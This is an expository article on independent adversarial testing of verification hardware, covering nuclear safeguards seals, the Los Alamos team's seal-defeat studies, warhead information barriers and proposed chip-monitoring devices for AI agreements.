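# Independent adversarial testing of verification hardware

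## What verification hardware is and who tests it

Verification hardware is equipment whose readings let one party check whether another is complying with a rule or agreement. Nuclear inspectors have used such equipment since the 1960s, and researchers now propose versions for the data centres where companies and governments train AI systems. The party under inspection may have good reason to cheat, so the equipment has to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it. In independent adversarial testing, a team that does not answer to the equipment's maker tries to defeat it first.

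Four roles recur in this subject. The prover has to show that it is complying, and the verifier decides whether to believe it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses these names for states that join an agreement on AI. Nuclear specialists call these two roles the host and the inspector. The builder designs, makes or repairs the hardware. The breaker, which many organisations call the adversary team or red team, tries to defeat it. A state often has more than one role, since under a two-sided treaty each country is the host at its own sites and the inspector at the other's.

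### A seal, a detector and a network tap

The simplest piece of verification hardware is a seal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it in its safeguards glossary as a tamper-indicating device that joins the movable parts of a container, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container. The seal reveals tampering but does not prevent it. An inspector seals a container of nuclear material and returns months later. If the same seal is still there and intact, the inspector concludes that nobody has been inside. Passive seals have no electronics and are identified by a number and unique marks on the body. One copper and brass model dates from the 1960s, according to the IAEA's *Small Device Big Effect*. Active seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of, for example, fibre-optic cable and logs every opening. In 2023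 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, including some on its own cameras and instruments. The glossary also requires the inspector to examine the container and how the seal was attached, because someone could get in through a loose back panel, for example, without disturbing the seal.

A radiation detector at a warhead store poses a harder problem. An inspector could confirm that a closed container holds a nuclear warhead by taking a gamma-ray spectrum, which would identify the isotopes inside and their proportions. But the spectrum would also reveal design secrets that no weapons state will share. An information barrier is the hardware and software between the detector and the display. It compares the full measurement with criteria that both sides have agreed on and displays only a simple result, such as a green or red light.

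The third example, a network tap in a data centre, is still largely a proposal. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips that constantly exchange data. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe devices, vetted by both sides, that would intercept this traffic and check it for discrepancies with the operator's declared use. Some versions could go onto existing chips, but the strongest would need new hardware next to the chip. They add that many of the technologies they survey do not yet exist or have not been stress-tested, and they expect the hardware-based ones to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

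### Trust in both directions

*International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (Johnston and Maerli, 2003) compares guarding one's own nuclear material with checking someone else's. Johnston led the vulnerability assessment team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and wrote from the perspective of someone who looks for ways to defeat security devices. In treaty monitoring, the country suspected of cheating owns the nuclear material and the building where inspectors install their cameras. Its staff have long, often unsupervised access to the equipment. They may even have to attach the seals themselves while inspectors watch, because fear of espionage can bar foreigners from touching the containers.

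The attacker also has far more resources than a thief. Johnston and Maerli estimate that a state has a million to a billion times the resources of an individual or small group. The estimate is rough and based only on the size of the group, but the state's advantage is hard to dispute, because it can hire specialists in electronics, encryption and covert entry and give them years to work. These specialists also don't face a burglar's risks, because they work on their own government's orders. For these reasons, Johnston and Maerli object to the habit of taking a device that works well in domestic security, making minor changes, and giving it to international inspectors.

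The verifier needs readings it can trust even though the prover has physical custody of the device. The prover is letting a foreign instrument into a sensitive site, so it needs to be confident that the instrument reports the agreed facts and leaks nothing else. A host state can insist on understanding and approving whatever the inspectors bring in. Harack and colleagues call the underlying conflict the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that demonstrates compliance may make the state less secure. They plan for the hard case, in which militaries and intelligence agencies use the AI systems that an agreement covers. The same two demands apply to individual chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for monitoring functions in AI chips that resist attackers up to and including states and also protect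 the chip owner's data and trade secrets.

These demands conflict. A prover that takes the device apart to look for a hidden transmitter learns how the device works, and therefore something about how to fool it. If the verifier doesn't allow this inspection, the prover cannot rule out a transmitter. Inspectors already face a mild version of this conflict. The IAEA authorises some equipment for joint use with a state or a plant operator, under written arrangements that protect the independence of the agency's conclusions. Under its rules, once someone has compromised a component critical to a device's security, the agency can no longer authenticate the information from that device or draw conclusions from it.

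A breaker who takes both demands seriously plays both a cheating prover, who tries to make the device falsely report compliance, and a spying verifier, who tries to get more information out of the device than the agreement allows. A test that covers only the cheating prover gives the host no evidence that the device is safe to admit.

### Kinds of test

Engineers use "verification" in a sense unrelated to treaties. A US committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s gave the usual definitions in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*: verification checks that a product matches its specification, even if the specification is bad, and validation checks that the product meets its operational goals.

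Functional testing checks whether equipment works when nobody interferes with it. For an electronic seal, the tester would check that the battery lasts, that the seal logs an opening, and that it survives a hot, damp storage hall.

In conformity testing, a tester checks whether the equipment meets each requirement in a written standard. Some requirements may concern security, such as the choice of encryption algorithm, but a product can meet every requirement and still be vulnerable to an attack that the standard doesn't cover.

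A vulnerability assessment is an attempt to find ways to defeat a device and to propose countermeasures. At the IAEA it is part of equipment authorisation, the process for deciding whether inspectors may rely on an instrument. Validation comes before authorisation and confirms that the instrument has its required design features and works safely and securely. The glossary describes a vulnerability assessment as a review "by the IAEA and/or by external experts", which leaves open who should do it.

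A penetration test is an attack on a system under agreed rules, usually at the request of the system's owner. The rules set which systems the testers may attack, what methods they may use and how long they have. The result shows only whether those testers got in within those limits.

In red-teaming, testers imitate a particular adversary, with that adversary's goals and resources, and attack the whole system. A red team testing a seal, for example, might deceive the clerk who stores the unused seals instead of attacking the seal itself. Practitioners use the term loosely, so a report labeled "red team" may describe a short penetration test.

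The differences matter most when the breaker finds nothing. Readers can judge such a null result only if they know how much time, money, skill and access the breaker had. They also need to know the threat model, which defines who may attack, with what access and resources, and which attacks are out of scope.

### What independence means

A breaker is independent if it does not depend on the builder for technical choices, management or money. These three criteria come from software engineering. The engineering association IEEE (2005) set them out in an annex to the 2004 edition of its standard 1012, which dealt with software. The current edition, which IEEE (2025) published in August 2025, also covers hardware.

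Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If they must share a tool with the developers, they test it first, because a fault in it could hide the same error from both groups. For example, a seal reader that the developers supply to the checkers could have such a fault.

Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the checking. It chooses what to examine, how and when, and sends its findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without asking the developers for approval.

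Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget. Without it, a developer in difficulty can divert the money and leave the checking unfinished.

IEEE grades five common arrangements on these parts. "Conditional" stands between rigorous independence and almost none.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
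| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably others than the designers | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
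| Embedded | The developer's own staff, within the development process | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The US Navy's Trident submarine programme used the classical form, with one naval laboratory writing the software and a different one checking it. The modified form lacks only managerial independence. The checkers have their own staff and a budget that nobody else can spend, but they report to the lead contractor, which does some or all of the development itself. The National Academies committee described this form as less independent, with the checkers taking both direction and funding from the same office as the developers. The integrated form weakens technical independence. The checkers have their own managers and money, but they sit in on the developers' reviews and read unfinished work, so they may come to see the problem as the developers do.

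None of the five arrangements lacks only financial independence, but an arrangement at NASA came close. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme's chain of command, but the programme paid for part of its checking. The committee therefore counted the office as managerially but not financially independent. It did not rate the office's technical independence, which would depend on whether its staff had worked on the software. The equivalent for verification hardware would be a laboratory that chooses its own attacks and reports directly to the inspectors but is paid by the camera's manufacturer.

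### The argument over separation

The argument for having someone other than the builder try to break the hardware has three premises, each of which may or may not hold for a given builder. The first is that builders bring the assumptions behind their design to the test. An engineer who believes that nobody can open a casing without marking the paint will design both the casing and its test around that belief. IEEE objects to internal checking for this reason, since a team that shares the developers' assumptions and working environment can miss the errors those assumptions hid.

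Another premise is that builders lose money or reputation when their product fails, which can discourage even honest builders from exposing its faults. Johnston and Maerli describe how security staff at a nuclear site can displease the managers responsible for security by reporting a weakness. International inspectors, whose job is to find problems, can at least in theory expect praise for the same report. A builder's test team is in a position more like that of the site staff.

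The last premise is that builders decide what a test covers. If the builder's threat model leaves out an attacker who has sole possession of the device for a week, testers may accurately report no flaws, but they will not have tested the device against the prover, who has it for a year and is not bound by the test's rules.

Some experience supports the argument. Air Force representatives told the National Academies committee that independent checkers had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and that developers were more careful simply because a capable team was present. But the Air Force had chosen to pay for such teams, and the committee gave no figures to support the testimony. The testimony also concerns mostly honest mistakes, whereas a hostile state studies the defences and finds ways around them. Shared assumptions and a narrow scope are therefore probably more dangerous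 in verification hardware than in Shuttle software, but the software record cannot show by how much.

One argument against separating testers from designers is that designers know the device better. They know which joint was a compromise and which chip was a late substitution, while an outsider may spend most of a contract finding out. Both IEEE and the committee count familiarity with the system as the real benefit of internal teams. That familiarity matters even more for verification hardware, because the attacker of most concern is a state that has the device and years to study it. An insider with the design drawings may simulate that attacker better than an outsider who has only six weeks.

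Outsiders' findings also tend to arrive late. The same Air Force representatives had found that the further a checking team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010), a conference paper on the website of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes the consequences of late findings for nuclear seals. Development takes years and uses money from several governments, so a bad result at the end can mean lost time, considerable extra expense or a seal that never enters service. Findings at that stage also meet the most resistance, because everyone involved has a reason to call them minor.

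Independent testing also costs more, because a second team needs its own tools, its own samples and time to learn. IEEE itself lets checkers share the developers' simulators where separate ones would cost too much. With warhead detectors, outsiders may also need access to secrets, and each additional person who learns how to defeat a device could pass the method on.

Bringing outside testers in early reduces the delay, but this is the integrated arrangement, and the testers lose some of the fresh viewpoint they were hired for. Giving them the drawings addresses their ignorance of the design, provided that they don't also pick up the builder's assumptions. The expense is easier to justify once a design is in service, because a flaw may then be present in thousands of copies controlled by the people with the most reason to exploit it.

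Case histories can partly settle how separate testers should be from the builder. If a device passed its builder's tests and outsiders with a modest budget then broke it, the case supports separation. If the outsiders succeeded only after they got the drawings, or if the builder's own staff had already found and reported the fault, the case supports having testers work much more closely with the builder.

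## Tamper-indicating seals and the teams that defeat them

Roger Johnston became head of the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos in 1992. By 2006 he and his colleagues had analysed hundreds of commercial and government seals and found ways to defeat all of them, spending little money and never needing sophisticated equipment. Their record is strong evidence against leaving such tests to the people who make or sell the seals.

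In 2005 the team included an artist, a former car-body repairman, an industrial psychologist, several physicists, mechanical technicians and some students with security clearances, an odd mixture for a weapons laboratory. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, wrote that the people who do this work well tend to be cynics, tinkerers, troublemakers and hackers. By then the team had worked for more than two dozen government agencies and companies. By 2010 Johnston was doing the same work, under the same team name, at Argonne, another US government laboratory. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, listed sponsors including US intelligence agencies and private companies, as well as the IAEA and the European nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, which both rely on seals to check states.

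### What the team tested and found

*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (Johnston, Garcia and Grace, 1995) reports that the team had examined 79 passive seal designs and that all of them failed. Governments were using or considering some of these designs for nuclear security, arms control and radioactive waste.

*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) extended the set to 94 designs: 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cables, 13 plastic seals, 10 metal ribbons, 10 bolts, 8 wire loops, 2 secure containers, 2 passive fibre-optic seals and 3 electronic seals. An attack counted as a defeat only if the attacker reached what the seal protected and left no evidence that the inspection procedure for that seal could detect. Cutting a seal off did not count, because the next inspector would notice.

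The team used only cheap, widely available tools and supplies, work that an ordinary machine shop can do, and information that manufacturers and users readily give out. Each attack had to be one that a well-practised person could complete alone. Under these rules the team demonstrated 132 defeats, between one and three for each design. The quickest took three seconds and the slowest 125 minutes. Carrying out an attack once cost between 15 cents and $750. Some attacks required the manual skill of an average artisan, but many did not. Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) credited four researchers with all 132 defeats.

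*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) covered a collection of 198 seal designs, which had grown to 244 by the time of *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006). About half of the 244 had critical, high-security uses, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards. The most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest.

| | 1996 study | 2006 study |
|---|---|---|
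| Designs defeated | 94 of 94 | 244 of 244 |
| Attacks in the analysis | 132 | 393 |
| Mean attack time | 4.3 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Median attack time | Not reported | 43 seconds |
| Mean cost of a first attack | $56 | $78 |
| Median cost of a first attack | Not reported | $5 |
| Correlation between seal price and attack time | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The fall in the mean attack time does not show that seals got worse, because the 1996 study may have counted more of the attacker's time. Johnston (2006), in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, a talk to a US-Russian working group in Moscow, counted only the time spent at the container. The 43-second figure is for an attacker who has already practised. The team needed a mean of 2.3 hours and a median of 12 minutes to devise an attack that eventually worked, and often much longer to become good at it.

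Price was a poor guide to security. The correlation between price and attack time was 0.10, so in a straight-line fit, price accounts for about 1% of the variation in attack time. Each extra dollar added 0.3 seconds on average, so a seal that cost $100 more would delay a practised attacker by about another half a minute. The fit is crude because a few very expensive seals can largely determine its slope.

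Johnston also concluded that expensive electronic seals were not substantially better than cheap mechanical ones, at least as people then designed and used them. Electronic seals have more parts to attack, and inspectors tend to trust the electronic reader even when the seal is obviously damaged. This comparison rests on less evidence than the one on price, since only three of the 94 seals in the 1996 study were electronic.

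How serious a defeat is depends on how closely someone looks afterwards. Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, sorted defeats into four types by the examination they would survive:

- Type 1 fools an inspector who follows the usual procedure.
- Type 2 fools an inspector who studies the outside of the seal with unusual care.
- Type 3 fools an inspector who opens the seal and studies the inside as well.
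- Type 4 fools the best forensic techniques available.

The team classified about 15% of its 289 defeats by then as type 4, because it could think of no method that would reveal them. Some known examination would have exposed each of the other 85%, though not the routine one, which a defeat evades by definition.

The team seldom got to check these judgements on real inspectors. Sponsors were usually content to watch a demonstration or look at some attacked seals, and rarely paid for blind trials, in which inspectors do not know which seals are genuine. Johnston describes two small trials of other kinds of seal. In one, at a conference on security seals in Santa Barbara, California, 72 tamper-detection specialists did no better than chance at picking out food and drug packages that an undergraduate had tampered with. In the other, volunteers who compared clay seal impressions with forgeries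 were wrong nearly a third of the time and judged too many impressions to be fake.

Neither trial involved the seals that nuclear inspectors use. But inspectors probably detect more tampering in trials like these than in the field, because they are on high alert when they know that someone may have attacked the seals. Managers also tend to send their best people to trials. In the field, wrongly accusing a plant of tampering can cause serious trouble, so inspectors are more likely to accept a doubtful seal.

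Johnston estimated that about 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures and another 30% had more complicated ones, so the studies do not show that seals are useless. Most of the countermeasures changed how people install and check the seal rather than the seal itself. One example was giving inspectors a genuine seal to compare with the one on the container, which few of them had.

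### How an assessment worked

Johnston's 2005 article sets out twelve steps for assessing a seal. The assessors first ask junior staff how people really use the seal, because managers, designers and vendors often have an incomplete or unrealistic picture. Next they handle the seal and experiment with it. The third step is a brainstorming session in which nobody may criticise an idea. Johnston encouraged suggestions involving space aliens and Elvis impersonators, on the grounds that a ridiculous idea sometimes leads to a practical one. The assessors discard the impossible attacks and rank the others only after they have gone back to the seal with these ideas in mind.

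In the sixth and seventh steps, they partly develop the most promising attacks and judge whether each is feasible. In the eighth, they devise countermeasures. The last four steps are to perfect the attacks, demonstrate them, rigorously test them, and rigorously test the countermeasures.

Sponsors were rarely willing to pay for those four steps, which are slow, expensive and hard to make realistic. Johnston adds that a vivid demonstration makes security managers uncomfortable. A sponsor who stops after the eighth step has an expert opinion that certain attacks would work and a list of repairs that nobody has tried to defeat. Johnston and Garcia point out that a repair can introduce a new weakness, so they recommend a fresh assessment after every change, which they say hardly ever happens.

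The team assessed both the seal itself and what Johnston calls the use protocol, which covers everything people do with a seal, officially or unofficially, from purchase and storage through installation and inspection to disposal. Johnston thinks defeating a seal is mainly a matter of fooling people. He counted at least 105 kinds of attack on seals, many of which exploit records, readers, suppliers or staff.

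Clients often made the assessors' work harder than a real attacker's. Some supplied one seal and wanted it back undamaged, although a good assessment uses dozens or hundreds and destroys some. A real attacker would seldom face that limit, since most manufacturers give samples away. Assessors also ran out of time and money, and an assessment has no natural end, because the best attack may be one nobody has thought of yet.

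For this reason Johnston and Garcia want every report to disclose who did the work, what qualified them and whether they had a conflict of interest. They also want it to give the number of attacks, how far the team developed each one, what each took to devise and carry out, and any inside information the team used. They ask for a public summary without sensitive details, so that outsiders can judge how thorough the assessment was without learning how to repeat an attack.

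### Why organisations resist bad news

Security managers look most successful when nobody reports a problem, so an assessor who finds one spoils their record. If a manager adopts the recommended repair, superiors and auditors may take this as an admission of past negligence. Many people also believe that a device is either secure or insecure, so they take a single flaw as proof that the whole product is insecure. Johnston and Garcia describe clients who came to treat the assessors as the problem. They add that effective assessments are rare where staff risk their careers by reporting too much.

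Manufacturers have a commercial reason not to tell customers how to counter an attack. Doing so would reveal that the attack exists, and Johnston says that companies fear losing sales.

Even clients who accepted a finding often did nothing about it. A typical manager was upset by the demonstration and asked whether there was a simple remedy, but relaxed on learning that there was and never adopted it. The logistics trade article *It's in the way that you use it*, in DC Velocity, quotes the complaint that such changes are "almost never implemented". Some organisations were so busy satisfying auditors and regulations that they overlooked whether anyone could get into the container.

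The owner of a product should not pick the people who assess it. Johnston and Garcia often found that a product's manufacturers, vendors or advocates had tested it and, unsurprisingly, found few vulnerabilities. An owner can get the same result from outsiders by hiring unqualified or unimaginative ones. Assessors who depend on the owner for promotion or the next contract also have a reason to be gentle. In his Moscow talk, Johnston therefore asks for independent assessors, a ban on retaliation, and a report that goes to the highest appropriate level before middle managers can edit it.

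All this comes from the team's own experience. Johnston and his colleagues do not count how many clients resisted or how many repairs clients adopted, and a team that sells assessments has an interest in the demand for them. The team was also only partly independent by the IEEE's criteria, because it chose its own attacks but sponsors controlled the money and so decided whether the work went beyond the eighth step.

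Johnston argues that an assessment that finds no vulnerabilities is worthless and should be redone properly, because he believes every device has many vulnerabilities. The evidence supports him for the seals of his day. A team defeated all 244 designs it tried, and often needed only minutes to think of a successful attack. An assessor who reports no vulnerabilities after several weeks is therefore more likely to have lacked skill, freedom or candour than to have examined a perfect seal.

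The claim is weaker as a general law. No evidence could refute it, because anyone who holds it will treat a test that finds no flaws as a failed test. It also gives assessors a reason to exaggerate trivial flaws, since clients who follow Johnston's advice will reject a report that finds none. Readers need full disclosure of effort to judge any null result, and it also helps them judge reported flaws, because it shows whether an attacker would need five dollars or five million to exploit them.

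### When the owner is the adversary

The team's published figures are for an attacker much like a thief, who works alone with cheap tools and wants to be quick. In international safeguards, the adversary is the inspected state. Johnston and Maerli write that international safeguards also differ from domestic ones in purpose, staff and secrecy.

| | Domestic safeguards | International safeguards |
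|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect and account for a state's own nuclear material | Check that a state is keeping its treaty commitments |
| Defender | The state that owns the plant | An international inspectorate |
| Likely adversary | Thieves, spies, saboteurs, terrorists or disloyal employees | The state that owns the plant |
| Plant staff, guards and fences | Help the defender | May help the adversary |
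| Secrecy about the defences | Normal | Limited, because the host can insist on understanding the equipment |

People who overlook the difference between domestic security and treaty monitoring make odd proposals. Johnston and Maerli were assured that existing security fences at Russian nuclear plants could help with treaty monitoring, even though the fences belonged to the country under inspection. They also point to the metal cup seal and the T-1 seal, which the United States developed for domestic use and the IAEA later adopted. Staff at US laboratories said the seals had been modified first, but Johnston and Maerli found the changes very minor. They question the IAEA's practice of leaving its instruments and calibration standards unattended inside the plants it inspects, often with only a seal to protect them.

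Johnston (2001) complained in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* that few existing seals seemed to have been designed with disarmament in mind. In *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) found that few seals, if any, were designed to allow for an installer with a hidden agenda. This is a particular problem in treaty monitoring, where the installer may work for the host.

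A thief has to defeat a seal quickly because a guard may come past, but a host state employs the guard. The team's median time of 43 seconds therefore means little for a seal in a state-owned store, where the attacker may have months between inspections. It matters much more whether the attack would escape detection in the examination that follows, and the four types of defeat are a better guide to that than the time it took. The studies also show only what cheap attacks can achieve, not how a seal that resisted them would fare against a government laboratory.

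The Los Alamos team proposed an "anti-evidence" seal to deal with some of these problems. A conventional seal has to preserve evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide that evidence or replace the seal with a counterfeit. An anti-evidence seal starts with a secret showing that nobody has opened the container, and erases it as soon as it detects an opening.

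One prototype, the Time Trap, contained less than $8 worth of parts. It generates a random key when an inspector sets it. If its sensor detects an opening, it displays the time and a short code calculated from the key and the time, then erases the key within microseconds. Inspectors who open the container later know which code should appear for that minute. If the display does not show it, someone has already opened the container. A forger who copied the hardware would still have to guess the key, with odds of one in 65,536 for a two-byte key and about one in 4.3 billion for a four-byte key.

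Those odds apply only to guessing. An attacker might instead find a way to read the secret or keep the sensor from reacting, and only a hostile test could show how hard that is. By 2006 the team had designed more than 20 kinds of anti-evidence seal, and under its own rule on conflicts of interest, someone else should try to defeat them.

### Assessors on the design team

Johnston says that a seal cannot "pass" a vulnerability assessment, any more than a person can pass an IQ test. The IAEA cannot take this advice literally, because it has to decide whether its inspectors may use a given seal, and a positive result from a vulnerability assessment is one of its conditions for deployment. The two positions are compatible if assessors report what it takes to defeat the seal and the agency decides whether that is difficult enough for the intended use.

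In 1998, the General Physics Institute in Moscow suggested bringing assessors in at the earliest possible stage of design to reduce the risk of a negative result at the end of development. Brockman, Johnston and three colleagues describe this approach in *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems*. A public-sector assessment team joins the designers and looks for inherent weaknesses before the design is final. The IAEA obtained the VOID-3, an improved adhesive label seal, in this way. Adhesive tapes had been the largest group in the 1996 study, and all 28 had failed.

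Designers who work this way can correct a weakness before the seal is built. Johnston had another reason to like the arrangement, since he and Garcia had argued in 2002 that designers are more likely to listen to assessors on their own team than to outsiders they see as the enemy. This approach costs more and delays the seal's entry into service. A sponsor gains if the reduction in the chance of a late failure, multiplied by the cost of such a failure, exceeds the extra cost of the early work. Brockman and colleagues give no figures for these quantities in their abstract, so the VOID-3 supports the idea without showing how much it saves.

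Johnston wanted assessors to be independent and also to be part of the design team, and he saw no contradiction between the two. There is still some tension, because assessors who join a design team lose some of their fresh viewpoint and would have to attack countermeasures they proposed themselves. They are poorly placed to notice if one of those countermeasures has created a new vulnerability.

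A team that helped design a seal can still give useful evidence by listing the attacks it tried, the weaknesses it found and the changes that followed. But the positive result that the IAEA requires should come from different people. They could have the drawings and many samples, and read the first team's list after making their own attempt. This second assessment would add cost, but less than it might seem, since the first team should already have removed the simple flaws.

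### Safeguards seals today

The IAEA still relies heavily on simple seals. It reported verifying 27,900 seals in 2021, of which more than 17,000 were passive. For decades the standard passive seal was the metal cup seal, one of the two American designs that Johnston and Maerli had criticised. Inspectors can confirm a cup seal's identity only by removing it and sending it to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

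According to Smartt's *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* (Sandia National Laboratories, April 2025), the agency drew up about 40 requirements for a successor in 2020. Inspectors should be able to verify the new seal on the spot with few tools, and it should have a unique identity and show tampering clearly. Smartt says these requirements are stricter than those commercial products meet. This limits how far the Los Alamos results, many of them for commercial seals, apply to the new generation.

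The IAEA announced its own design, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, in 2022. Nuclear Engineering International reports that it is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with a unique pattern on the surface. The IAEA began with pilot use, planned to deploy more from 2023 and intends eventually to replace all the cup seals. Meanwhile, Sandia and Oak Ridge, another US government laboratory, developed two alternatives, both called Puck. One has additional electronics that transmit its identity from a distance, for use in stores of spent nuclear fuel, where inspectors have many containers to check and are exposed to radiation while they do it.

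Verifying seals on site is quick and spares the agency from shipping them to Vienna. But it makes the handheld reader part of the security system, so any assessment of the seal has to include the reader and the inspector who relies on it. If fewer seals return to headquarters, the agency will also have fewer chances to examine them outside the host's control.

Smartt also gives the cup seal's age as a reason to retire it. Adversaries keep working on ways to defeat a seal while it is in service, so she recommends replacing seal types periodically. A favourable assessment therefore loses value over time, even if the seal itself does not change.

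Funding complicates the choice of who should do the testing. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* (2022) put the unfunded part of the agency's verification work at €69.1 million for those two years, up from €45.7 million in 2018–2019. The agency depends on support programmes in 22 member states and regional bodies for new equipment, outside experts and access to nuclear plants for tests. A state that helps to develop a seal may later have the same seal on its own containers. The builder and the prover then answer to the same government, so a breaker from a different laboratory in that country is not independent enough.

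An even harder task is to track transport casks and maintain continuity of knowledge, the assurance that nothing has changed since the last check, without an inspector present. In January 2026 the IAEA named this as one of 17 top priorities for which it needs outside support, according to a summary in *IAEA保障措置の将来像* ("The future of IAEA safeguards") from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). The host's staff could be alone with the cask and any seal on it for the entire journey, so a breaker who tests equipment for this purpose should have at least as long alone with it.

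## Warhead measurement devices built for two distrustful states

A seal can reveal that someone has opened a container, but an inspector also needs to know whether a warhead was inside when the seal went on. A state that has agreed to dismantle warheads could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. To rule this out, the inspector has to measure the object itself, but without learning the amount and arrangement of its plutonium and uranium, which weapons states keep secret.

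Past treaties between the United States and Russia avoided the need to examine individual warheads by counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note that inspectors under one of these treaties, New START, could use only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. A treaty that also limited warheads in storage would require inspectors to examine individual warheads.

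### Turning a secret measurement into a yes or no

According to the Arms Control Association's *Verification on the Road to Zero*, Washington and Moscow first demonstrated an information barrier, with its simple pass-or-fail display, in the Joint Verification Experiment. The experiment accompanied a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) quote a definition of an information barrier that covers procedures as well as technology, so rules about who carries the device and who may stand near it are part of the barrier. An attacker can exploit those rules as well as the technology.

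Designers have two ways of deciding what counts as a pass. In the attribute approach, the two sides agree on a few properties, such as the presence of more than 2 kg of plutonium, and the device checks each one. The device needs no stored secret, and inspectors can test it on unclassified plutonium of known mass. But an object that isn't a warhead might have all the agreed properties.

In the template approach, the device compares the object with a recording of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, such as one inspectors picked at random from deployed missiles. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat. But the recording has to be stored where the host cannot replace it and the inspector cannot read the design secrets it contains.

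### Two separate approvals

Each side must approve the device for its own reasons. Through authentication, the inspector gains confidence that the device works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. (In computer security, "authentication" usually means checking a user's identity.) Through certification, the host gains confidence that the device is safe to use near nuclear weapons and neither stores nor transmits secrets. A box with a lamp wired permanently to green would leak nothing, so a host could certify it, but it would be useless to an inspector.

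Certification also gives the host an opportunity to tamper. Under New START, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, with the inspectors present, and stored it in its own building between uses. The inspectors mainly checked that the neutron counter responded to a known neutron source. Vavrek and colleagues say there was little or no testing of the counter's software for tampering. Such limited checks may be acceptable for a device that mostly confirms the absence of nuclear material, but a device that identifies warheads would be more complex, and the host would gain more by cheating.

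The most difficult moment comes after the measurement, when the inspector may want to take the device away and examine it, but the host has strong reason to keep it because it has processed secret data. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) set two conditions for a viable system: the host does not object to its use on classified items, and the inspector has high confidence in the result. They concluded that no system had met both conditions at once after thirty years of research.

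### Who built the barriers and who attacked them

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the problem together in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. Scientists at the Russian nuclear centre VNIIEF designed a device called AVNG, with support from Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory. It checked whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. The initiative ended before the device was ready. The two governments finished it under another agreement and demonstrated it in Sarov, Russia, in June 2009, using several kilograms of plutonium.

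Three US laboratories built a second device to support the initiative and demonstrated it to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000. It checked six attributes of plutonium and needed five computers, four to collect data from the detectors and one to combine the results. An inspector would have had to authenticate all five.

Yan and Glaser describe the builders and the demonstrations but mention no team that tried to defeat either device. A demonstration to the other side's experts is useful because they can ask awkward questions, but the builders choose what to show. Much of this work was intended for the Mayak facility in Russia. Russia later decided to store only plutonium in unclassified forms there, so inspectors never used attribute measurements on warhead components at Mayak.

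The best-known American template device is the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which Sandia developed between 1999 and 2001. It descends from equipment that staff at Pantex, the US warhead assembly plant, had used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium components in containers. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) point out in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that TRIS reduces each measurement to 16 numbers. In tests at Pantex, TRIS reliably identified various types of weapons and components. A later version had a tamper-indicating enclosure and a tag made of reflective particles. Both are in effect seals and need their own adversarial testing.

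The published results for TRIS concern its ability to distinguish genuine objects, and again Yan and Glaser name no one who tried to defeat the device. Even a blind trial would not show whether it resists cheating, because such a trial tests the detector's accuracy, while a cheating host would tamper with the electronics or build an object designed to pass. In one blind experiment, Oak Ridge's Nuclear Material Identification System, which had no information barrier, correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components.

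Another American project tried to make tampering harder before the equipment was built. Between 2005 and 2008, the builders of the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System bought commercial parts "blind", so that suppliers would not know which ones to alter, and selected parts at random. But they also chose a computer that ran a version of Windows XP, which is far too large for an inspector to check completely.

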